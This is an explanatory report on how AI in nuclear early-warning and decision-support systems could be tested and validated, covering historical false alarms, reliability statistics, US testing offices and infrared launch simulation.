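# Sharing Testing and Validation Practices for AI in Nuclear Command Systems

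## What do nuclear warning systems do, and how is a system with AI in it tested?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, computers, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US military splits NC3 into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces, and managing them (keeping weapons and crews safe and ready). Warning of an attack is part of monitoring.

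The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2024), found that all nine nuclear-armed states had shown an interest in bringing advanced AI into their militaries. Several research institutes and expert groups have proposed that these states share their methods for testing AI in warning and decision systems, while keeping the systems themselves secret. They hope this will make false alarms, which are reports of attacks that are not happening, less likely on every side. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real attack that the system fails to report. Whether sharing methods would help depends on what warning systems do and what testers can find out about them.

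### From a hot spot to a president's briefing

More is public about the US warning chain than any other. When a long-range missile is launched from a silo on the far side of the Arctic, its engines burn for three to five minutes. During that time, the exhaust gives off enough infrared radiation for a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up to detect it against the Earth. The satellite relays the reading to a ground station, where software compares the brightness and movement of the hot spot with known rocket profiles and makes a first estimate of the missile's type, launch point and rough heading. Crews on shift check the estimate and decide whether to send it further up the warning chain.

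Then the engines cut out, and the satellite has little left to detect. The warheads coast through space for most of the roughly half-hour flight. Large ground radars pick them up some minutes after the satellite's report, once they rise above the radar's horizon. The radar track gives the warning centre a count of the objects and a prediction of where they will land.

Both streams of data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. Officers there check that the sensors are working, find out whether anyone had announced a missile test or space launch, and consider whether an attack of that size from that direction makes sense. The command then states how confident it is that North America is under attack. If confidence is high enough, senior officers brief the president by conference call on the attack and the options, including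 waiting. If the missiles are coming over the Arctic, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive less than fifteen minutes after launch, which leaves less time for every step.

Warning centres check satellite warnings against radar, and radar warnings against satellites. Satellites measure heat and radars measure echoes, so a cause that misleads one should not mislead the other. US officers call this use of two kinds of sensor dual phenomenology. In October 1960 a new US radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers treated them as a missile attack. The Moon has no rocket exhaust, so a heat-sensing satellite would not have reported a launch. In September 1983 sunlight reflecting off high cloud led the Soviet satellite network to report several launches from the United States. The duty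 officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and Soviet radars never detected a missile.

Requiring satellites and radars to agree makes false alarms much rarer. If each raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if each kind of sensor catches 99 attacks in 100, a system that requires both will catch only about 98, and waiting for the radar takes minutes that the president may want.

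The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the two sensors fail for separate reasons. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes supposedly independent systems fail together. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. The error entered after the point where the sensors' data met, which is where a designer would naturally put AI that merges the two feeds.

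Not every nuclear-armed state can run this cross-check. The United States and Russia have both kinds of sensor, and China has been building both. The others have partial coverage, rely on an ally, or go without.

### Warning, decision support, and two kinds of AI

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and processing that detect launches and assess whether an attack is under way. A decision-support system is software that gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for commanders and leaders. In the alarm above, the program that matches a hot spot to a rocket profile is part of the early-warning system. A program that condensed the radar track, recent intelligence and the response plans into one page for the conference call would be a decision-support system.

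A second sensor can contradict a mistaken launch report within minutes. A summary can mislead even if everything in it is true, for example by leaving out an announced space launch or listing the retaliatory options first, and radar can't detect those errors.

Both kinds of system can run on fixed rules or on machine learning. With fixed rules, an engineer writes the logic. For example, a rule might label a hot spot a launch if it stays above a certain brightness for a set number of scans and moves along a known path. Anyone with access can read the rule and predict the output. With machine learning, developers supply many examples labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Nobody writes the resulting logic, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers. SIPRI pointed out that engineers must keep updating fixed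 rules by hand, and that the rules work poorly in situations no engineer foresaw.

Fixed rules have been part of NC3 since the cold war. According to SIPRI, warning systems use them to identify the launch and trajectory of ballistic missiles, then pass the result to human operators for validation. There is less evidence of machine learning in NC3, and most of it comes from surveillance and missile defence projects. India was planning 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and looking into deep learning (machine learning with large layered networks) for radar. The US Missile Defense Agency had reportedly invested in AI to handle large data sets and improve threat detection. Russia was reportedly developing an AI control function for its S-500 air-defence system. None of these projects shows that a nuclear warning system uses a learned model today.

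The public record on AI for decision support contains little beyond statements of its potential. SIPRI listed command and control as one area where machine learning might help, and saw signs that armed forces would use it for decision support across military operations. It also gave several reasons why adoption might be slow, including unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack and a shortage of good data. It cautioned that secrecy around nuclear programmes severely limits information on plans and practices. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much AI there is to test in any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

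### What the four words in TEVV mean

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether a system meets its specification and is fit for its real use. People often use these four terms interchangeably, but a hypothetical machine-learning classifier in the satellite ground station can help distinguish them. The classifier only labels each heat source as a missile launch or not. It can learn from real launches, since states test missiles and launch space rockets every year, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack.

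Testing means running the classifier under controlled conditions and recording what it does. Suppose testers feed it 10,000 recorded heat sources, made up of 200 launches and 9,800 wildfires, gas flares, volcanoes and sunlit clouds. It flags 198 of the launches and 49 of the other sources.

Evaluation means working out what those records imply for a decision. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, draws the line in the same place: the test process collects data, and evaluation analyses the data and compares expected with actual performance. The choice of measure matters a great deal here. The classifier labelled 99.5% of the sources correctly, which sounds splendid, but a program that answered "not a launch" every time would have scored 98%. Three other figures are more useful:

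- recall, the share of real launches that it flagged: 198 of 200, or 99%;
- precision, the share of its launch labels that were right: 198 of 247, or about 80%;
- the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sources that it flagged: 49 of 9,800, or 0.5%.

Verification means checking the classifier against its written specification. The classifier would pass a specification that required a recall of at least 98% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

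Validation checks whether a system is suitable for how people will use it. The same classifier could fail validation even though it meets its specification, because the specification allows too many false alarms. If the satellite registers 20,000 hot spots a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would give crews 100 false launch labels daily, and within a week they would stop taking the labels seriously.

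### A testing programme, in order

For about 70 years the US Air Force tested systems in two separate stages. Developmental testing checked whether a system met its technical specification. Operational testing then had representative users try it in conditions as close to combat as possible. A system went into service only after it passed. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because a model in service is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and needs continuous retraining and retesting. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, made the same case in its 2021 report. The National Academies quoted its call for a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) "framework and culture" that runs through a system's whole life.

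The US Department of Defense (DoD)'s Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing by what is being tested. It runs a joint programme of software tools for testing models and publishes separate frameworks for testing systems integration and how well a system suits its operator. The most detailed public procedure is *DoD Manual 5000.101*, on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which took effect on 9 December 2024. Together with the National Academies' study, these documents give a testing programme of roughly seven steps.

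It begins with the data, before any model exists. Under the manual, a programme must document where its data came from, how developers prepared them, and what their limits are. Labels need as much care as recordings: the National Academies committee wanted labellers with training in both the tools and the data, and a labeller who marks a space launch as a gas flare teaches the classifier the same mistake. The manual then separates four sets of data. (The "validation" set has nothing to do with validation in the TEVV sense. The two fields simply chose the same word.)

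| Data set | Use in the classifier example | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the classifier; may not serve as evidence of operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Drawn from the same population; used to follow the learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished classifier's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with the testers |
| Independent test | Shares no instance with the other three; measures the classifier on cases new to its makers | No |

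Testers next run the system on held-out data, which played no part in training. This independent set must resemble real operations, contain spurious and erroneous inputs, and include cases unlike the training data. It may contain synthetic data, which are artificial sensor records from a simulation or a generative model, and it should grow over time. It must also have no instances in common with the training set. To apply this rule properly, testers must keep all scans of a launch in the same set. A satellite records one launch over many scans, and if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising a launch from its training data. The manual also notes that training twice on identical data can produce two different models, so a good score for one training run does not carry over to the next.

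The third step is to try to fool the model. The Department of Defense manual calls for measures of robustness against adversarial inputs and gives examples of techniques. Fuzz testing feeds in malformed or random data to see what breaks. Differential testing gives two versions the same input and compares the results. Combinatorial testing tries combinations of conditions, such as low sun, thin cloud and a failing detector all at once. For the launch classifier, the testers would have to think like both an opponent who wants to hide a launch and one who wants to provoke a false alarm with decoy fires or tampered data.

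Testers then put the classifier into the larger system. Engineers often compress a model to fit the hardware at the station, and compression can change its behaviour, so the manual has testers check for such changes. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of an error, which in a warning chain means tracing how a wrong label affects other parts of the system. If the radar software takes the classifier's label as a cue and searches harder in that part of the sky, or lowers its threshold there, the two sensors are no longer independent, and testing each one separately could miss this.

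The fifth step tests the system with its operators. The manual covers response time, workload, ease of use and physiological measurements of the operators. Testers need to know whether crews accept the classifier's labels unchecked or ignore them. A simple way to find out is to plant wrong labels during an exercise and count how many the crews catch. Such exercises can combine real equipment, people in simulators and simulated forces, which the US military calls live, virtual and constructive testing.

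After that, a cautious programme would move to shadow operation, in which the new system runs on live data beside the existing one and nobody acts on its output. Testers log every case where the two systems' results differ and find out which was right. According to the National Academies, some makers of self-driving cars similarly selectively record the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree, because those are the most useful for improving the model. Months of shadow operation would give a far better measure of the classifier's false alarms than any stored data set, since fires, flares and cloud turn up every day, but only indirect evidence about missed attacks.

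The last step has no end date, because rockets change, sensors age, and new gas fields light up regions that used to be dark. The National Academies committee described a cycle for the Air Force of detecting drift in the model's behaviour, retraining it with the new observations, and testing the result under both the old conditions and the new ones. It is easy to skimp on that testing, but an update that stops false alarms over a gas field may also make the classifier miss more missiles launched nearby, and only rerunning the old tests will reveal this. The equipment must also record its own data in a usable form, which planners have to arrange years ahead. CDAO also asks managers whether they have decided in advance what would lead them to retire a system.

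In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E" (test and evaluation). The finding is directly relevant to nuclear warning because the department includes the Space Force, which operates the US missile-warning satellites and radars.

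The 2024 manual partly filled the gap, and it covers missile defence and secret special-access programmes as well as ordinary weapons purchases. But it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system such as a launch classifier is trained on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI until testing procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that drafted the page for the president's conference call.

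### The US testing offices in 2026

The guidance has kept growing, though the offices that would apply it have shrunk. In February 2025 the Department of Defense's office for developmental testing issued *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on the earlier, engineering stage of testing, with a section on the CDAO's frameworks.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently assesses whether new weapons work and that had issued the AI manual. Its staff was to fall from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader), and it was to lose its contractors within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth called the functions he was cutting redundant and said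 the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. His memo did not change the office's statutory duties.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on 30 June 2026 that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. This is a steeper fall than the earlier figure shows because GAO counted authorised posts rather than people at work. Staffing had recovered only to 45 positions by September 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight dropped from 265 to 173 in a single year, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of that drop was routine, since GAO's reasons for it included completed tests, cancellations and mergers, as well as DOT&E's own decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. Under the 2024 manual, DOT&E must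 approve any departure from the AI testing procedures by a programme it oversees, so a programme removed from oversight no longer needs that approval.

Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their own background, and named electronic warfare as a gap in their expertise. Electronic warfare includes jamming and deceiving sensors, so a warning system's testers would want that expertise. GAO described a risk that weapons will reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a fielded system with an undetected fault. Its figures cover weapons of every kind and do not count nuclear command systems separately.

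The CDAO, which now sits under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, is also being restructured. A GAO report of October 2026 found that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire during the restructuring, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), a round-up of coverage in Defense News and Stars and Stripes. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage.

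In the summer of 2026 DOT&E also took its public reports offline, including material that had been available for years, and restricted them to holders of a Pentagon access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) put the total cuts by then at some 74% of staff and nearly 80% of budget. It also noted that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports to Congress online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that public reports are a key part of the office's work because they help ensure that critical deficiencies are fixed. A defence official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities from them. An exchange of testing methods would not require results for named weapons, which the reports contained,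 but an official with this fear is likely to raise it about anything that testers propose to send to Moscow or Beijing.

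## How much can be proved about a warning system that has never seen an attack?

Even a fully staffed testing office would have to work with the records that exist, and for nuclear warning these are lopsided.

### The records that exist

The most useful records come from launches that would happen anyway. States test their long-range missiles, usually one or a few at a time and towards a known target area. Space agencies and companies launch more than 200 rockets into orbit each year, and for the first few minutes these look much like long-range missiles to a satellite. Recent wars have added records of real attacks. Russia has fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine since 2022, and Iran fired large salvos at Israel in 2024 and 2025. Testers can use these salvos to see how a classifier copes with many launches at once. But shorter-range missiles burn out sooner and fly lower than intercontinental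 ones, so a classifier that handles them well may still do badly on intercontinental missiles.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) argues that launches are too rare to train a warning model well, so developers will fall back on simulations built from intelligence about other states' missiles. Any errors in that intelligence would carry over into the training. A model trained mostly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might also misclassify a new North Korean one. Data for decision support are even scarcer. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) notes that there have been only a few nuclear crises to learn from.

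The largest body of data comes from days without a nuclear attack. Satellites have watched for missile launches since the early 1970s, which gives about 20,000 such days. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts the conference calls that US command posts held on such days to discuss sensor readings. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Over those eighteen months, officers convened four threat assessment conferences, the next stage up, which brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened a missile attack conference, the final stage, which includes the president.

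There are no records of a large nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles might leave silos and submarines within minutes of each other. There are also no records of a nuclear attack that the attacker tried to mask, for example by jamming radars, blinding satellites or feeding false data into the warning network.

### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out what a run without failures proves. Suppose a system fails on each trial with a fixed probability p, and the trials do not affect each other. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still believable after a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

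(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so a system has to be much better than that to have a fair chance of passing.

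The rule of three only works for independent trials, and repeated frames from one sensor are not independent. Suppose a classifier sees 60 test launches, with 200 satellite frames of each, and makes no mistakes. Dividing 3 by 12,000 frames suggests a miss rate below 0.025%. But all the frames of one launch share the same rocket, weather, sun angle and sensor, so if the classifier gets one frame right, it will probably get the next one right too. Only the 60 launches count as separate trials, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/60, or 5%, which is 200 times higher.

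Days without an attack raise a milder version of the problem, because glare and weather follow the seasons and a June without false alarms is poor evidence about September. The rate of false signals can also change. By Hart and Goldwater's count, command posts held about four routine calls a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in early 1980, so no single rate fits both periods. A record without false alarms also applies only to the version of the model that was running. If developers retrain a model every year, each version has at most 365 days without a false alarm, which supports only an upper bound of 3/365 a day, or about one false alarm every four months.

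How low does the rate need to be? The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, one would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly report, and 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

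(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000 on any given day, false alarms must be about equally rare for an alarm to be as likely real as false. By the rule of three, showing this through observation with 95% confidence takes about 3 million days without a false alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Clean days needed to show the rate | In years |
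|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a day | 1% | 30,000 | 82 |
| 1 in 100,000 a day | 9% | 300,000 | 820 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 a day | 50% | 3,000,000 | 8,200 |

Satellites have been watching for only about 20,000 days, so observation could not yet have established even the rate in the top row.

Nobody can measure the chance of attack, and it changes with events. If it rose to 1 in 1,000 a day during a grave crisis, an alarm from the same system would be real about 91% of the time. Officers are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, unless the crisis has also made false alarms more common. That may well happen, because crises bring exercises, jamming and military movements.

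### Two sensors and a shared fault

Checking satellites against radar makes a low false-alarm rate much easier to prove. If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day only 1 day in 1,000,000. Showing that each sensor meets the 1-in-1,000 rate takes 3,000 days without a false alarm. The two tests can run at the same time, so they take about eight years instead of 8,200.

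All of that gain depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that once in 50,000 days, on average, a common-mode failure, such as a bad software update or a corrupted feed that both processing systems use, makes both sensors report an attack. The combined false-alarm rate is then about 21 in 1,000,000 a day, and the share of alarms that are real falls from about half to between 4% and 5%. The eight-year trial would probably not reveal the shared fault, because there is a 94% chance that it would not occur during the trial.

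Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. To guard against bugs, some projects have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, reviewed an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained that this happens partly because some inputs are hard, so if one version gets an input wrong, another team's version is more likely to get it wrong too. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini), found that separate versions still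 help somewhat.

Satellites and radars are more plausibly independent of each other than two programs that read the same data, but machine learning could weaken that independence. If one contractor trains both the satellite classifier and the radar classifier on scenarios from a single simulator, a mistake in the simulator could end up in both classifiers.

### Why missed attacks are different

Each day without an attack provides evidence about a warning system's false alarm rate, but only a real attack can test whether the system would miss one. Because the system has never faced an attack, its record fits any miss rate from 0% to 100% equally well. A program that always answered "no attack" would have a perfect record so far. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct "no attack" results can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is.

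Test launches help a little. If a system catches all of 300 launches, its miss rate for launches of that kind is probably below 1%. That figure applies to an attack only if the attack resembles the tests, and an attacker has every reason to make it different. A warning can also fail when the sensor works. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley recall the two US Army privates whose radar picked up the aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor in 1941, 137 miles out, and who were told by headquarters that the aircraft were friendly.

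This imbalance can distort how developers tune a system. If they raise the threshold for an alarm, the logs show fewer false alarms within weeks but never show the greater chance of missing an attack. Nuño and Standley argue that something similar happened with the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The ground software issued a report only when several sensors agreed, which made false alarms rarer but detection less likely. Insiders called this "the silent sensor syndrome".

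### False alarms on record

Investigators have published more about NORAD's alarms of 1979 and 1980 than about any others. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. This was probably the alarm that led the Pentagon to telephone Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, in the early hours. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom wondered afterwards how to use the four or five minutes that would have been left. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible impact points for one of them included the United States.

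GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said that alarms like these could happen again because no system can cover every exception. Testers could add decaying rocket bodies to a test set once someone had thought of them, but there would always be objects nobody had thought of. GAO judged that NORAD could have prevented the other three alarms, on 9 November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980.

Test activity caused the alarm of 9 November, when simulated attack data got into the live system. No test of the warning software's accuracy would have found the fault, because the software was processing the data correctly. NORAD lacked a barrier between testing and live operations, and it later built a separate site in Colorado Springs for developing and testing software.

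On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed Soviet land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's command post received a report of submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before the alert ended.

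Hart and Goldwater found that officers had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly checked that its lines were open by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

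On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it while the lines to the command posts were still connected, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers would very likely have found the weakness before the false alarms if they had deliberately corrupted outgoing messages on equipment disconnected from the command posts. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, and before June 1980 it kept no record of spurious ones, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. Afterwards it changed the format of the line-check messages, added a display of outgoing messages and began checking that each message matched its source data.

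The Defense Secretary told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In 1985 testimony, GAO blamed the false warnings on a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and put the cost of fixing them at more than $16 million. False events were still occurring then, according to GAO's summary of the testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

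No comparable official investigation of the Soviet alarm of September 1983 is public, and most accounts rely on interviews with Stanislav Petrov and other retired officers. Su and colleagues cite the alarm as an example of the danger of using an immature or insufficiently tested system. Most accounts blame the alignment of the Sun, high cloud and a satellite around the autumn equinox. Testers could have found the fault by replaying the satellites' view through a full year of sun angles, if they had thought to include sunlit cloud.

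No investigation of the alarm of 25 January 1995 has been published either. According to press reports and officials' later statements, Russian radar operators tracked a rocket from Andøya in Norway whose path resembled that of a missile from a US submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, and within minutes its track showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, though some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. The radar had worked properly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem, but an exercise that followed a launch notice from the foreign ministry to the radar crews might have.

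### Can testing ever show a very low failure rate?

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before anyone proposed machine learning for nuclear warning. Their usual target for the most critical aircraft software was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with that chance of failing in a 10-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

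They also considered a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to fix 23 more bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test data for a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so fixing later ones improves reliability less.

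Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in Bayesian terms, as a question of what an observer should believe after seeing the evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for some time without failure should give it only an even chance of running that long again. On this looser standard, an even bet on a million days without failure still requires a million such days of evidence. An observer needs strong prior grounds for confidence to get there sooner, and they doubted that a good development process could supply them. If a method has produced five successful systems out of five, their formula gives the sixth a six-in-seven chance of success.

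Aviation regulators responded by setting no numerical target for software errors and certifying software on the quality of the development work. Some practitioners defend this because such targets are impossible to demonstrate. Others want better practices but think probabilities are misleading for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, answered that engineers need probabilities to compare one set of practices with another. They also complained that readers had turned their argument into a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. How much testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. High reliability is far easier to show for a small program with one simple job than for an air traffic control network.

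A more practical reply is to rely less on the software. In the early 1990s, British guidance for nuclear power stations limited the failure rate that could be claimed for safety-critical software to 1 in 10,000 demands at best, which left separate mechanisms to provide the rest of the protection. A warning centre following this approach would assume only the modest reliability that testers can demonstrate for a classifier, and would keep raw satellite and radar feeds that bypass it. Strategic Air Command had such feeds in June 1980, and after that month's false alarms it told its duty officers to compare them with NORAD's messages, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

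Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation*, also from NASA, proposes designing systems from the start with few interacting parts, so that engineers can prove things about them. This suits the parts of a warning system that follow fixed rules. Engineers could prove, for instance, that a message always carries the same missile count as the data behind it. The approach helps much less with a learned classifier, because nobody can write down a complete mathematical definition of what a missile launch looks like from orbit. Even a sound proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong.

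*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly like medical residents. The military would first field a system's least risky function under supervision and log what the system would have done with the riskier ones. As evidence built up, the military would add functions and reduce supervision. Like shadow operation, this would reveal little about missed attacks.

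Testers could also run tests much faster than real life. Butler and Finelli accepted that this can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that makes few decisions. If a warning system made one decision a day and a computer could test each day's decision in a tenth of a second, 3 million days would take about three and a half days of computing. A real warning system makes decisions all day long, so testing it would take more computing, though probably still a practical amount. Finding 3 million different days to test on is harder. Satellites have recorded about 20,000, and replaying them adds no new trials, so a simulator would have to supply more than 99% of the total. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computers make large-scale testing practical, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct.

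## What can synthetic and simulated data prove?

A simulator can generate three million different simulated days, but each one contains only what its programmers thought to include. The conclusions testers can draw depend on which parts of the simulation someone has compared with real launches and which are guesses about an enemy.

### Building a simulated launch

To simulate a satellite record, engineers start with the rocket's exhaust, or plume. They calculate how the hot gas flows out of the nozzle, which gives its temperature and chemical make-up at each point. From those they work out how much infrared radiation the plume gives off at each wavelength. *Design of Compact Mid-Infrared Cooled Echelle Spectrometer*, a paper on an infrared instrument, identifies turbulence and re-ignition as the distinguishing features of a rocket plume, so the calculation has to cover chemistry as well as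 flow.

Next, a program uses the rocket's thrust, mass and drag to compute its height, speed and direction from moment to moment. Height affects the plume's brightness as well as its position, because the plume spreads out as the air thins.

The radiation then has to get through the atmosphere. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense*, a review article, explains why designers favour wavelengths that air absorbs strongly, around 2.7, 4.5 and 6.3 micrometres. Little radiation from the ground escapes at those wavelengths, so a rocket that has climbed above most of the air stands out against a dark background. A simulated rocket should therefore be faint at lift-off and brighten as it rises. An error in that timing will also make the simulated warning time wrong.

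Clouds and sunlight make up much of the background. According to the same review, sunlight scattered by cumulus cloud can interfere with detection at wavelengths below 2.5 micrometres. A simulator that omits sunlit cloud could not reproduce the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school, has built a simulator called ASSET that covers the chain from scene to sensor. Fernandez (2019), in *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors*, describes how it works. ASSET starts from a picture of the scene and scales it to a chosen range of brightness. For each point and wavelength it then computes:

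radiation at the satellite = (reflected sunlight + heat given off by the scene) × share that gets through the air + radiation from the air itself

*Investigating Detectability of Infrared Radiation Based on Image Evaluation for Engine Flame* adds an engine plume to such a scene by first working out which pixels the plume covers. It then takes the plume's radiation at each wavelength, subtracts the part blocked by the air and the sensor, and adds up the rest.

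The last stage is the sensor. The optics blur the image and add some of their own heat. The detector turns photons into electrons, and its electronics turn the electrons into whole numbers called counts. Suppose 100,000 photons hit a pixel during one exposure and the detector converts 70% of them, giving 70,000 electrons. Photons arrive at random, so repeated exposures would vary by about the square root of 70,000, or 265 electrons. At 20 electrons per count, the pixel reads 3,500, give or take 13. The program then adds the detector's other sources of noise.

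The result is a series of images in which the developers know exactly which pixels contain a missile. According to *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool*, the Air Force Institute of Technology's web page about ASSET, developers need large volumes of data with that certainty, and real sensors cannot practically supply it. ASSET's sponsors include the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, whose missile analysts also supported Fernandez's work.

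### Comparing the simulation with real measurements

Fernandez checked the sensor model in ASSET against a high-speed laboratory camera, averaging 500 frames taken in darkness and 500 taken under even light. In the dark, with a 30-millisecond exposure, the camera's pixels averaged 547.1 counts with a standard deviation of 151, and the model's averaged 547.6 with a standard deviation of 155. Under light, the variation caused by differences in pixel sensitivity was 387.1 counts in the camera and 386.9 in the model. The match under light is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fernandez had estimated the setting that controls this variation from the same camera.

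An older version of ASSET, which scattered the fixed differences between pixels at random, did just as well on the dark-frame figures, with a standard deviation of 154. But in the real camera those differences formed a pattern that repeated every 32 columns, presumably because of small differences between the circuits that digitise the signal. An engineer comparing averages would miss these stripes, and a classifier trained on images without them might treat them as unusual in service. Fernandez's version adds such patterns based on the sensor's layout.

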